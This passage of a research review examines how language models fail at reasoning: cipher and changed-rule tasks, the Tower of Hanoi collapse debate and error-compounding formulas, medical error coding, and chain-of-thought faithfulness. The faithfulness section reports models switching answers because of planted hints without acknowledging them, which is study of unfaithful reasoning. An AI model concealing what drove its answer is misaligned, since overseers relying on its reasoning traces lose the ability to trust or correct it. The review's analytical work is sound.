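min(*n*, 26 − *n*) steps

To decode a shift of 20, for example, GPT-4 can move each letter 6 places forward instead of 20 back. It sometimes chose the right distance but the wrong direction, which would turn a coded G into A instead of M. Prabhakar and colleagues found such errors with all four of the large shifts they examined in detail, so some of the errors that look random are systematic.

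### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Another way to make a task rare is to keep the method and change a rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 tasks, one of which was adding two-digit numbers in different bases. In base 9, a solver carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 16, the solver first adds 7 and 6 to get thirteen, which is one nine with four left over, then writes 4, carries 1 and gets 44. Someone who still carried at ten would answer 43.

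A low score could mean that the model had not understood the instruction. As a check, the researchers also asked for the next whole number after a given one, which requires knowing when to carry. These are GPT-4's results with step-by-step prompting, except for the check:

| Base | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, no worked examples | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
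| Addition, 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Next-number check | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. This supports the idea that task probability affects performance. The worked examples cut the gap between bases 10 and 9 from about 60 points to 12. Wu and colleagues emphasize that a gap remained, but the improvement shows that the score without examples greatly understated what the model could do.

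The other tasks showed similar drops. GPT-4 judged whether chess openings were legal with 87.8% accuracy under the normal rules, but only 53.6% when the knights and bishops swapped starting positions. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 always identified the new positions correctly when asked, but this is much easier than following four moves from an unfamiliar position, so it may still have had some difficulty with the new rule.

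Changing a task's rules can also make the task itself harder. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Wu and colleagues expect that people could adapt given enough time, but neither they nor McCoy and colleagues tested people on the same problems. Similarly, changing the numbers in a school word problem may make the calculation harder.

### Reasoning models and later tests

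McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested whether training in reasoning removes these effects. They gave several of the original tasks to o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It improved most on the rare variants. When asked to join the second letters of words, GPT-4 had scored 3%, while o1-preview scored 99.9%, and 100% for first letters.

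Output probability still affected o1-preview's accuracy, which on shift ciphers ranged from 47% on the least likely sentences to 92% on the most likely. Differences between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared in the first tests, but scores near 100% leave little room for a difference. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1-preview again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12, but only when the sentences were unlikely.

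The number of tokens the model used before answering is another measure of difficulty. On all four tasks that varied output probability, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common versions, even where accuracy was almost equal. The other three tasks with a rare version showed no such difference. Some of the extra tokens may reflect sensible checking, because a decoded message that makes no sense is usually a sign of a mistake.

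o1-preview appears to be the newest model that researchers have put through McCoy and colleagues' original tests. Later work covers only parts of the question. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o decoded between 0% and 36% of texts exactly with a shift of 12, depending on the test condition. One of its examples fits the Bayesian account well. With a shift of 3, "udnler coptzh" stands for the nonsense words "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o got the second word right but turned the first into "ranker".

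*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose premises contradicted familiar facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) asked small Gemma and Llama models to guess the cipher shift behind random letters. No shift is better supported than another, so the guesses can show which shifts a model favours but not how well it decodes.

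These results can't show how large the effects are in the leading models of 2026. A new test would need harder items, since the original ones may be too easy to reveal a difference. Researchers would also have to record whether the model could run code, because a short program decodes nonsense text shifted by 12 letters as reliably as news text shifted by 13.

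## The Tower of Hanoi: failed reasoning or accumulated slips

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk makes the solution longer but leaves the rules unchanged, so the puzzle can show how long a model can keep following a simple procedure.

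To free the largest disk, the player first moves the other *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg. The player then moves the largest disk once and puts the others back on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the smallest number of moves for *n* disks, then

*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi but failed almost completely on slightly larger ones. They took this as a sign of a basic limit in the models' reasoning. Critics replied that the tests were flawed, or that small slips had added up over a long answer.

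### A fall to zero

The researchers, at Apple, used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi**, as above.
- **Checker Jumping:** *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
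- **Blocks World:** stacks of blocks have to be rearranged into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk Hanoi puzzles and almost none with nine disks.

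Two other results seemed to point to a failure of reasoning. As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer reasoning traces. Near the point of failure the traces became shorter, although most were well below the length limit. The models also failed at about the same size of Hanoi puzzle when the prompt gave them the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues had expected carrying out a given method to be much easier than finding one.

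They report the same result for Checker Jumping, but that test is weaker. The procedure in the prompt tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

### Impossible crossings

The clearest mistake in the Apple study was counting unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as model failures. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The revised Apple study leaves these cases out, and Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings to solve.

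In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) found that a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better. They gave it only solvable crossings, ten times each. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the size the Apple researchers used for two and three pairs, and it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three.

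The 100-pair puzzle has a simple solution in which two pairs repeatedly cross together and one pair brings the boat back, so no actor is ever without their agent. This takes 197 crossings and requires no search. The result is therefore weak evidence about planning, but it shows that the model could write nearly 200 correct moves in a row when the pattern was simple.

### Answers that are too long

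A second objection was that the Hanoi solutions would not fit within the output limit. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move, so the limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13. The models failed at around eight or nine disks, so the limit itself can't explain those failures. Lawsen suggests instead that models stop early because a full answer would be long, and quotes one that wrote out part of the pattern and ended "to avoid making this too long".

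In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandon the task as too long. They gave six reasoning models Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks and had a panel of language models look for this behavior in the traces. Giving up in this way accounted for 73.4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66.3% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 10.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The first two are the models whose traces the Apple researchers studied, so stopping early may explain much of the shortening they saw.

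The researchers call this behaviour context anxiety and attribute it to poor estimates of length. Models overestimated their token use by about 24% when their traces contained such worries and underestimated it by 19% otherwise. But the models gave these estimates after finishing, so the figures can't show that an overestimate made them stop.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The program is a standard textbook example, so a model could write it from memory. Still, a model that already knows the algorithm would gain little from seeing it in the prompt, which fits the Apple result. Such a model may be unable to carry out hundreds of steps without an error.

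### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all *T* tokens are right is

*p*ᵀ

For *T* = 10,000, this is 36.8% if *p* = 0.9999, and 0.0045%, or about 1 in 22,000, if *p* = 0.999. At 10 tokens per move, 10,000 tokens is roughly the length of the ten-disk solution. The table applies the same formula to other sizes:

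| Disks | Moves | Tokens | All correct, *p* = 0.999 | All correct, *p* = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.004% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 1.7% |

If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p* = 0.99, its accuracy on the whole puzzle falls from 73% with five disks to less than 1% with nine. On a graph this would look like a sudden collapse, although the chance of a slip on each move never changes. Accuracy falls so quickly because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong.

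Shojaee and colleagues reply that random sampling is not the main cause. When they had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it failed slightly earlier, at eight disks. This rules out one source of slips but not all of them. If the most probable token is wrong, a model that always chooses it will make the same mistake every time.

They also note that the first wrong move in the ten-disk puzzle usually came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. This is good evidence that the output limit didn't cause the failures, but it is also what we would expect if occasional slips accumulated. If each move has a 1% chance of being wrong, the first error will come at move 100 on average.

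Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. This fits less well with a constant risk of error per move, under which the first error should come at about the same point on average in both puzzles. The position of the first error would vary widely between attempts, so a few examples prove little, but a consistent difference would mean that the risk per move depends on the number of disks.

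Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of long answers by dividing the Hanoi puzzle into stages. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a few moves, and the next prompt started from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more, which the researchers attribute partly to limits in its reasoning. Each answer is shorter in this design, but errors still compound because all 255 moves of the eight-disk solution have to be right. With 99% accuracy per move, only about 8% of attempts would succeed.

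The results of their other experiment are harder to explain as accumulated slips. Two copies of the model took turns making moves and began to struggle with only four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. This looks like a failure to plan, though it may come from the way the two copies shared the task.

### A threshold for small errors

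Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed a more detailed account of how slips accumulate. At each step of a repetitive task, a model needs only a few earlier tokens, such as two digits and a carry. Its attention should ignore the rest, but in practice they may have a small influence. The account then has four parts:

1. Each irrelevant token slightly shifts the list of numbers from which the model chooses its next token.
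2. The model chooses the token closest to this list, so a small shift makes no difference.
3. In a longer task, more irrelevant tokens contribute, and the largest shift tends to grow.
4. If that shift crosses a threshold, the model writes a wrong token.

To turn this into a formula, Raju and Netrapalli assume that the largest shift has *q* independent components, each normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation proportional to the length of the task, *c*. Accuracy is the probability that the total shift stays below the threshold:

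*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function, an integral from zero to infinity, and γ is the same integral from zero to the value after the comma. Their ratio is therefore between 0 and 1.

The parameter *r* measures the noise each token adds, relative to the threshold. When *r* is higher, accuracy starts to fall at a shorter length. The parameter *q* is roughly the number of directions in which an error can push the answer, or the number of plausible wrong tokens. It mainly affects the shape of the curve.

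For *q* = 2, the formula simplifies to

*a* = 1 − *e*^(−1/(*rc*²))

The table compares this curve, with *r* = 0.0001, with independent errors at a rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100:

| Length | Threshold formula | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,600 | 0.4% | 0.06% |

Independent errors lower accuracy from the first step. In the threshold formula, accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks, because small shifts do no harm, and then drops faster. For very long tasks, it declines more slowly, in proportion to *c* to the power −*q*.

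The two accounts also differ in what causes an error. If errors are independent, each step has its own chance of going wrong, regardless of earlier mistakes. Raju and Netrapalli instead argue that the same slightly wrong attention settings operate throughout an answer, so a token that causes errors early on will keep causing them. Some answers then contain clusters of errors while others contain none.

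### Eight tasks and 200,000 prompts

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. The tasks were reversing a list, repeatedly multiplying and adding, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed method, binary addition, and multiplication by 7,869.

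Their version of Hanoi always had ten disks, with randomly ordered labels to prevent the use of memorized solutions. The model had to list the first *c* moves by a fixed rule. It wrote the move number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counted from the right, identified the disk. Move 12 is 1100, for example, so the third-smallest disk moves. This requires no planning, yet accuracy fell as *c* increased, and the formula fitted the decline well. The fitted values imply that accuracy fell to 50% at about 37 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 69 for Flash and 130 for Pro.

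This version seems to be harder than the ordinary puzzle. For 255 moves, the formula gives DeepSeek-R1 an accuracy of about 0.2%, compared with the 18.2% that the Apple researchers found with eight disks. Converting numbers to binary may cause extra errors, or memorized solutions may have helped in the ordinary version.

The formula fitted most of the other tasks well, but it overestimated Flash's accuracy at reversing short lists and failed completely for Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told Pro to add digit by digit, its results fitted the formula.

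They also had Flash rewrite the numbers as polynomials before multiplying, so that 352 becomes 3*x*² + 5*x* + 2. This labels each digit with its place, which should help if attention to the wrong digits causes errors. The fitted noise rate, *r*, fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, and Flash did better than Pro did with the ordinary prompt. This result supports the account more directly than the shape of a curve does, although the new prompt also made the model write out more of its working.

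A good fit does not establish the cause, because Raju and Netrapalli did not measure attention inside the models, and a formula with two adjustable parameters can match many curves that start high and then fall. The assumption about how noise grows is also uncertain. If the shifts from different tokens were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and *c*² in the formula would become *c*. That version fitted the data equally well on average. The researchers prefer *c*² because it gives smaller values of *q*, which are easier to read as a number of rival tokens. But even those values range from 0.24 to 13.9, and it is unclear how to interpret a value below 1 as a count.

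The experiment shows that accuracy can fall when a model only has to follow a given rule, but it doesn't establish that the original models failed for this reason, since many of their failures may have come from stopping early.

### Hard steps in newer models

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, measured errors one step at a time. They gave models the best strategy for Hanoi or Checker Jumping, but no record of earlier moves, and asked for a single move and the resulting position. This removes any effect of a long answer.

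On Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time at any step. An 8% error rate would ruin a long solution, but taking a majority vote at each step can correct the errors. If 11 independent answers each have an 8% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong only about once in 12,000 votes. Pushkin and Abbé cite work by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, who used step-by-step voting to complete a million-step task without an error.

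Checker Jumping produced a different pattern. Most steps had almost no errors, but o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time with at least 12 checkers on each side, as did GPT-5.2 with 15. Voting can't correct these steps, because the wrong answer gets the most votes. o4-mini typically left out one checker when it copied a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 typically added one. These errors recur under identifiable conditions, so they are closer to a subtraction bug than to a slip. Neither a constant error rate nor a general collapse of reasoning describes them well.

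The models did better when they looked further ahead. In Pushkin and Abbé's method, when the first answers disagree, the model predicts eight steps at a time, and a program combines predictions that start from the current and the previous position. Combining them can help because a step that is hard at the start of an answer can be easier when the model reaches it from the step before. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, which take 323 moves.

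In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles and again reported that accuracy fell abruptly. They argue that real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually, so an abrupt fall indicates brittle shortcuts. But they also give the compounding formula and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, which undermines this inference. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the puzzle sizes at which the tested models failed don't establish current limits.

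### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The compounding formula assumes that a mistake doesn't affect later steps. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested this by putting a wrong solution in the prompt and asking the model to check it before solving the problem again. They used 11 models and eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points. On selected problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong draft had these effects:

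| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The set had only 13 problems, chosen because the open models solved them only some of the time, so the drops in accuracy may be larger than on a typical test. Accuracy generally still fell when the models were told in the prompt that the draft was wrong.

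In one of the puzzles, the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Each answer can be drawn as a tree of operations, so Cheng and colleagues could measure the difference between two answers by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. Answers written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers written without one, which suggests that the models reused parts of its structure.

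An error can also persist because later steps build on it. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger and number each record. After about 100 steps, the experimenter added 10 to the model's latest count. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When each later message included the correct count, the model returned to it in all 20 runs, usually within one step. Adding 1 to the last number is a sensible way to count, so the later errors all came from one wrong value, not new slips.

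The model ran with reasoning switched off, which may have affected the result. Serval cites Sinha and colleagues, who found that earlier errors made new ones more likely in models of every size they tested, but that the effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Cheng and colleagues' models did reason and were still affected, though their context contained a complete wrong solution instead of a record of small errors.

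These effects can lower a Hanoi score only if the first mistake comes in the reasoning trace, before the final answer, because one wrong move in the final list already makes the answer a failure. Shojaee and colleagues found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, it had often settled on a wrong solution early in its trace and used the rest of its tokens without recovering.

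## Medical diagnosis: classifying errors in written reasoning

A program can't check every step in a doctor's reasoning the way it can check every move in a puzzle, so researchers who study misdiagnosis read the reasoning and sort its errors into types. Some now do the same with language models' reasoning traces. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) conclude that models fail in the same way as novice doctors, by settling on an answer too early. This conclusion depends on a reliable way of classifying errors and on traces that show what produced the diagnosis.

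### Asking for findings in rounds

Medical exam questions usually supply all the relevant findings, but in OncoRounds, a test built by Braitsch and colleagues, the model must request them. A specialist wrote 20 new cases of blood cancer and related diseases, so the cases were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Each case begins with the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. At every turn, the model either requests one item, such as a blood count, or commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. It does this in three rounds: a first visit, a hospital stay, and a final stage when genetic results and the full treatment history become available.

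The best of the 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall. On average, models requested about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds and 26% in the third. Those that requested a larger share tended to score higher (*r* = 0.69). This correlation doesn't show that missing information caused the wrong answers, because a more capable model may both request more useful information and use it better. Giving the models every finding would have helped separate these explanations, but the study had no such condition.

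### One lesion, three labels

To classify errors in the traces, the researchers adapted a scheme from the physician Pat Croskerry's work on how doctors reason. It has five cognitive biases and three "process errors": invented information, contradictions, and overlong lists of possible diagnoses. Three of the biases are central to the study's conclusion:

- **Premature closure:** accepting a diagnosis before checking it adequately.
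- **Search satisficing:** ending the search after finding one plausible explanation, for example by missing a second disease.
- **Anchoring:** holding on to a first impression despite evidence against it. In the experiments described earlier, the anchor was a number, but here it is the model's own first idea.

In one case, a 70-year-old man had a new lump on his left ankle, with swelling and discoloration. Before requesting any further information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed seven possible diagnoses, with Kaposi sarcoma first and lymphoma sixth. Kaposi sarcoma is a cancer that often affects people with weakened immune systems, including those with HIV. When the model received the information that the man was taking two drugs that prevent infections, it assumed that he had HIV. It also attributed his low blood counts to HIV and kept Kaposi sarcoma as its leading diagnosis throughout the first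 round. The man did not have HIV. He was taking the drugs because of earlier cancer treatment, and the lump was a relapse of his lymphoma.

The coder labelled this error anchoring. Claude Opus 4.6 also settled on Kaposi sarcoma, although it had noticed that the colour was unusual for that disease, and the coder called this premature closure. When Kimi K2 Thinking favoured the same diagnosis, the coder called it availability bias, the tendency to favour whatever comes to mind easily. In explaining all three labels, the coder wrote that the model "anchored" or "anchors" on Kaposi sarcoma. If the same mistake can receive any of three labels, counts of each error type are not very informative.

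### Errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations

Seventeen models provided full reasoning traces. The coder found errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%), each covering one model's reasoning in one round of a case. Error rates ranged from 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM 5 to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. Some evaluations contained two errors, bringing the total to 93. The coder rated 10 of these as highly serious.

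Braitsch and colleagues report that process errors were more common than biases, which is impossible under their own definitions. The three most common types they report, search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring, are all defined as biases. Only three less common types are left as process errors, so process errors can't outnumber biases. Perhaps they counted search satisficing and premature closure as process errors in the results.

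Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 17 language models under evaluation, labelled the errors. One of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 evaluations, but at an error rate of 8.8%, only about four of those would contain an error. The study includes no measure of agreement on the error labels. Its agreement score of 0.804 comes from a different task, in which other language models and a specialist judged whether diagnoses and treatments were correct.

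The study also doesn't test whether a coded error makes a wrong diagnosis more likely. Across the 17 models, the published error rates and diagnosis scores correlate at about −0.68, so models with more coded errors generally diagnosed less well. But GLM 4.7 and GPT-OSS 20B had similar diagnosis scores, 65.8% and 64.2%, despite error rates of 3.3% and 25%. The coder found only one error in Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces, and the diagnosis in that trace was correct.

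Part of the correlation may come from the coding. The coder was told to judge each step by the information the model had at the time, but the coder's comments often cite the correct diagnosis. With access to that diagnosis, the coder may look harder for a bias when the model's answer is wrong.

Most failures had no coded error. Over the three rounds, about 55% of the 32 models' diagnoses were wrong or incomplete, far more than the share of traces with a coded error. The coding scheme excluded incomplete investigations and missed findings because the benchmark measured them in other ways. In addition, 91% of the evaluations were rated good on a separate rubric for the quality of clinical reasoning. The study's summary describes these ratings as "decorrelated" from accuracy, but the correlation across models was 0.56.

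### Agreement corrected for chance

When errors are rare, two coders can agree on most traces merely because both usually find nothing. Suppose they code 100 traces with these results:

| | Second coder: error | Second coder: no error |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: error | 3 | 6 |
| First coder: no error | 6 | 85 |

They agree on 88 of the 100. But each reports an error in 9% of traces, so if they assigned their labels at random at that rate, they would still agree 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.91 = 83.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders achieve:

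κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement here is (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Both coders found an error in only 3 of the 15 traces in which either did.

The 0.804 for agreement on whether answers were correct is a weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement between "correct" and "incorrect" more than one between "correct" and "partially correct". It is a good result for that task, but it is not evidence that coders can tell premature closure from anchoring.

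High agreement wouldn't show that the categories are the right ones, either. Two coders with the same instructions could consistently apply a label that groups unrelated failures together. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a study from 2025, a language model also sorted diagnostic failures:

| Failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate hypotheses | 348 |
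| Premature closure | 291 |
| Inadequate investigations | 90 |
| Errors in assigning disease codes | 9 |

That study classifies inadequate investigations as a limit of medical knowledge and concludes that knowledge is the smaller problem. Braitsch and colleagues classify a failure to request tests as a fault in reasoning. A model that orders too few tests could therefore be judged ignorant in one study and biased in the other.

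### Other reasons to stop or persist

Some coded failures have causes that the human categories don't cover. In one case, MiniMax M2.5 correctly identified a bone marrow cancer but missed a second blood disease. The coder called this search satisficing, although it also noted that problems with the benchmark's interface had kept the model from getting the bone marrow results. In another case, a summary of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it considered requesting genetic results but decided that the final round required an answer. The benchmark also ended cases after too many invalid requests, which gave models another reason to stop making requests.

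Qwen3 Next 80B kept the wrong diagnosis for a transplant patient, and the coder labeled this anchoring. The trace refers to the benchmark's "partially correct" mark for this diagnosis in the previous round, and a few lines later it lists the diagnosis as correct. Keeping an answer that has just received partial credit is different from keeping a first impression. Doctors don't get a score halfway through a case, so a scheme based on doctors has no category for this behavior.

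Braitsch and colleagues also looked for anchoring in the diagnoses. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were not fully correct, 65.6% were still not fully correct in the last round. But 58.4% of all last-round diagnoses were not fully correct, so most of this persistence would be expected without anchoring, and harder cases or weaker models could explain the rest. The standard for a fully correct diagnosis also rose with each round. In one case, models lost credit for omitting details such as the leukemia's genetic risk group, even though they had correctly changed their diagnosis from a pre-leukemic disease to leukemia, which an anchored reasoner would not have done.

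Researchers can test for premature closure more directly by giving a model questions on which it should not commit to an answer. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from medical multiple-choice questions. Five leading models still chose one of the remaining options for 55% to 81% of the questions in one set and 53% to 82% in another. Safety-focused prompts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. This test does not require interpreting a trace, but a model may pick the least bad option because exam questions normally have a correct answer among their options.

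### Hints that change the answer

Even a perfect classification of errors would describe only the text of a trace, which may not show how the model reached its answer. To test this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C", and keep the cases in which the model switches to C. If it doesn't mention the hint, they call the trace unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the reasoning behind the answer.

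*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the history of this method. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a suggested answer, or a pattern in where the correct option appeared, could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its explanation. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. These rates are low, but Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention such cues considerably more often than other models.

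Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and collected 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. Two methods then judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The first was Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second was a keyword search that accepted almost any mention, with three other models judging the traces in which it found nothing. These are the results for six of the models:

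| Model | Claude's judgement | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |

Over all 12 models, the two methods gave rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other. The methods differed most on the professor hint, with rates of 53.9% and 97.3%. For hints of this kind, Young reports a kappa as low as 0.06 between classifiers. A trace can mention the professor's opinion and then give other reasons for the same answer, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as an acknowledgement.

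The wording of the hint matters too. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The difference therefore doesn't show that models have become more faithful since 2025.

The final answer, which the user sees, may be less informative than the trace. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers.

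### Does leaving out a hint make a trace unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that these tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A short explanation can't list everything that influenced an answer, and a hint may influence the answer through the trace without being mentioned in it.

To test this, they took traces that never mentioned the hint and separated two effects on *p*, the probability of the hinted answer:

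direct effect = *p*(hint, old trace) − *p*(no hint, old trace)

indirect effect = *p*(no hint, new trace) − *p*(no hint, old trace)

The model wrote the old trace without the hint and the new trace with it. Suppose *p* is 10% with no hint and the old trace, 40% if the researchers add only the hint, and 35% if they swap in only the new trace. The direct effect is 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. If the new trace were just a justification added afterwards, swapping it in should not change *p*. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Results for two larger models were more mixed.

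This is good evidence that a reasoning trace can influence the answer yet omit what shaped the trace itself. In a medical case, the written reasoning may really have led to the diagnosis, but a coder still couldn't see why Kaposi sarcoma came up first.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the other traces were merely incomplete. But if each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A model that hides the hint in seven of eight traces could therefore get almost the same score.

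The study also illustrates the problem with raw agreement. The model that judged whether traces mentioned the hint agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These figures imply a kappa of about 0.2. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, their conclusions held.

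### Patterns in 192,000 traces

Researchers can also code traces for the elements of reasoning they contain, rather than for errors. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) defines 28 such elements, including checking a step, working backwards from a goal and noticing the limits of one's own knowledge. GPT-4.1 marked each element in every trace as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2).

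The first version of the study covered 171,485 traces from 17 models and 54 from people who solved problems while thinking aloud. According to The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*, that version found that people used more abstraction and monitored their own thinking more than models did. The revised version has 192,212 model traces and 1,346 human ones, and adjusts for the length of each trace. On 30 shared problems, models now show 25 of the 28 elements more often than people do, including abstraction. People still show more awareness of their own limits and of their situation. The change in results is a reason to be cautious about differences based on a few dozen human traces.

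The most important result for error analysis concerns wrong answers. These are average scores on the shared problems, adjusted for length:

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

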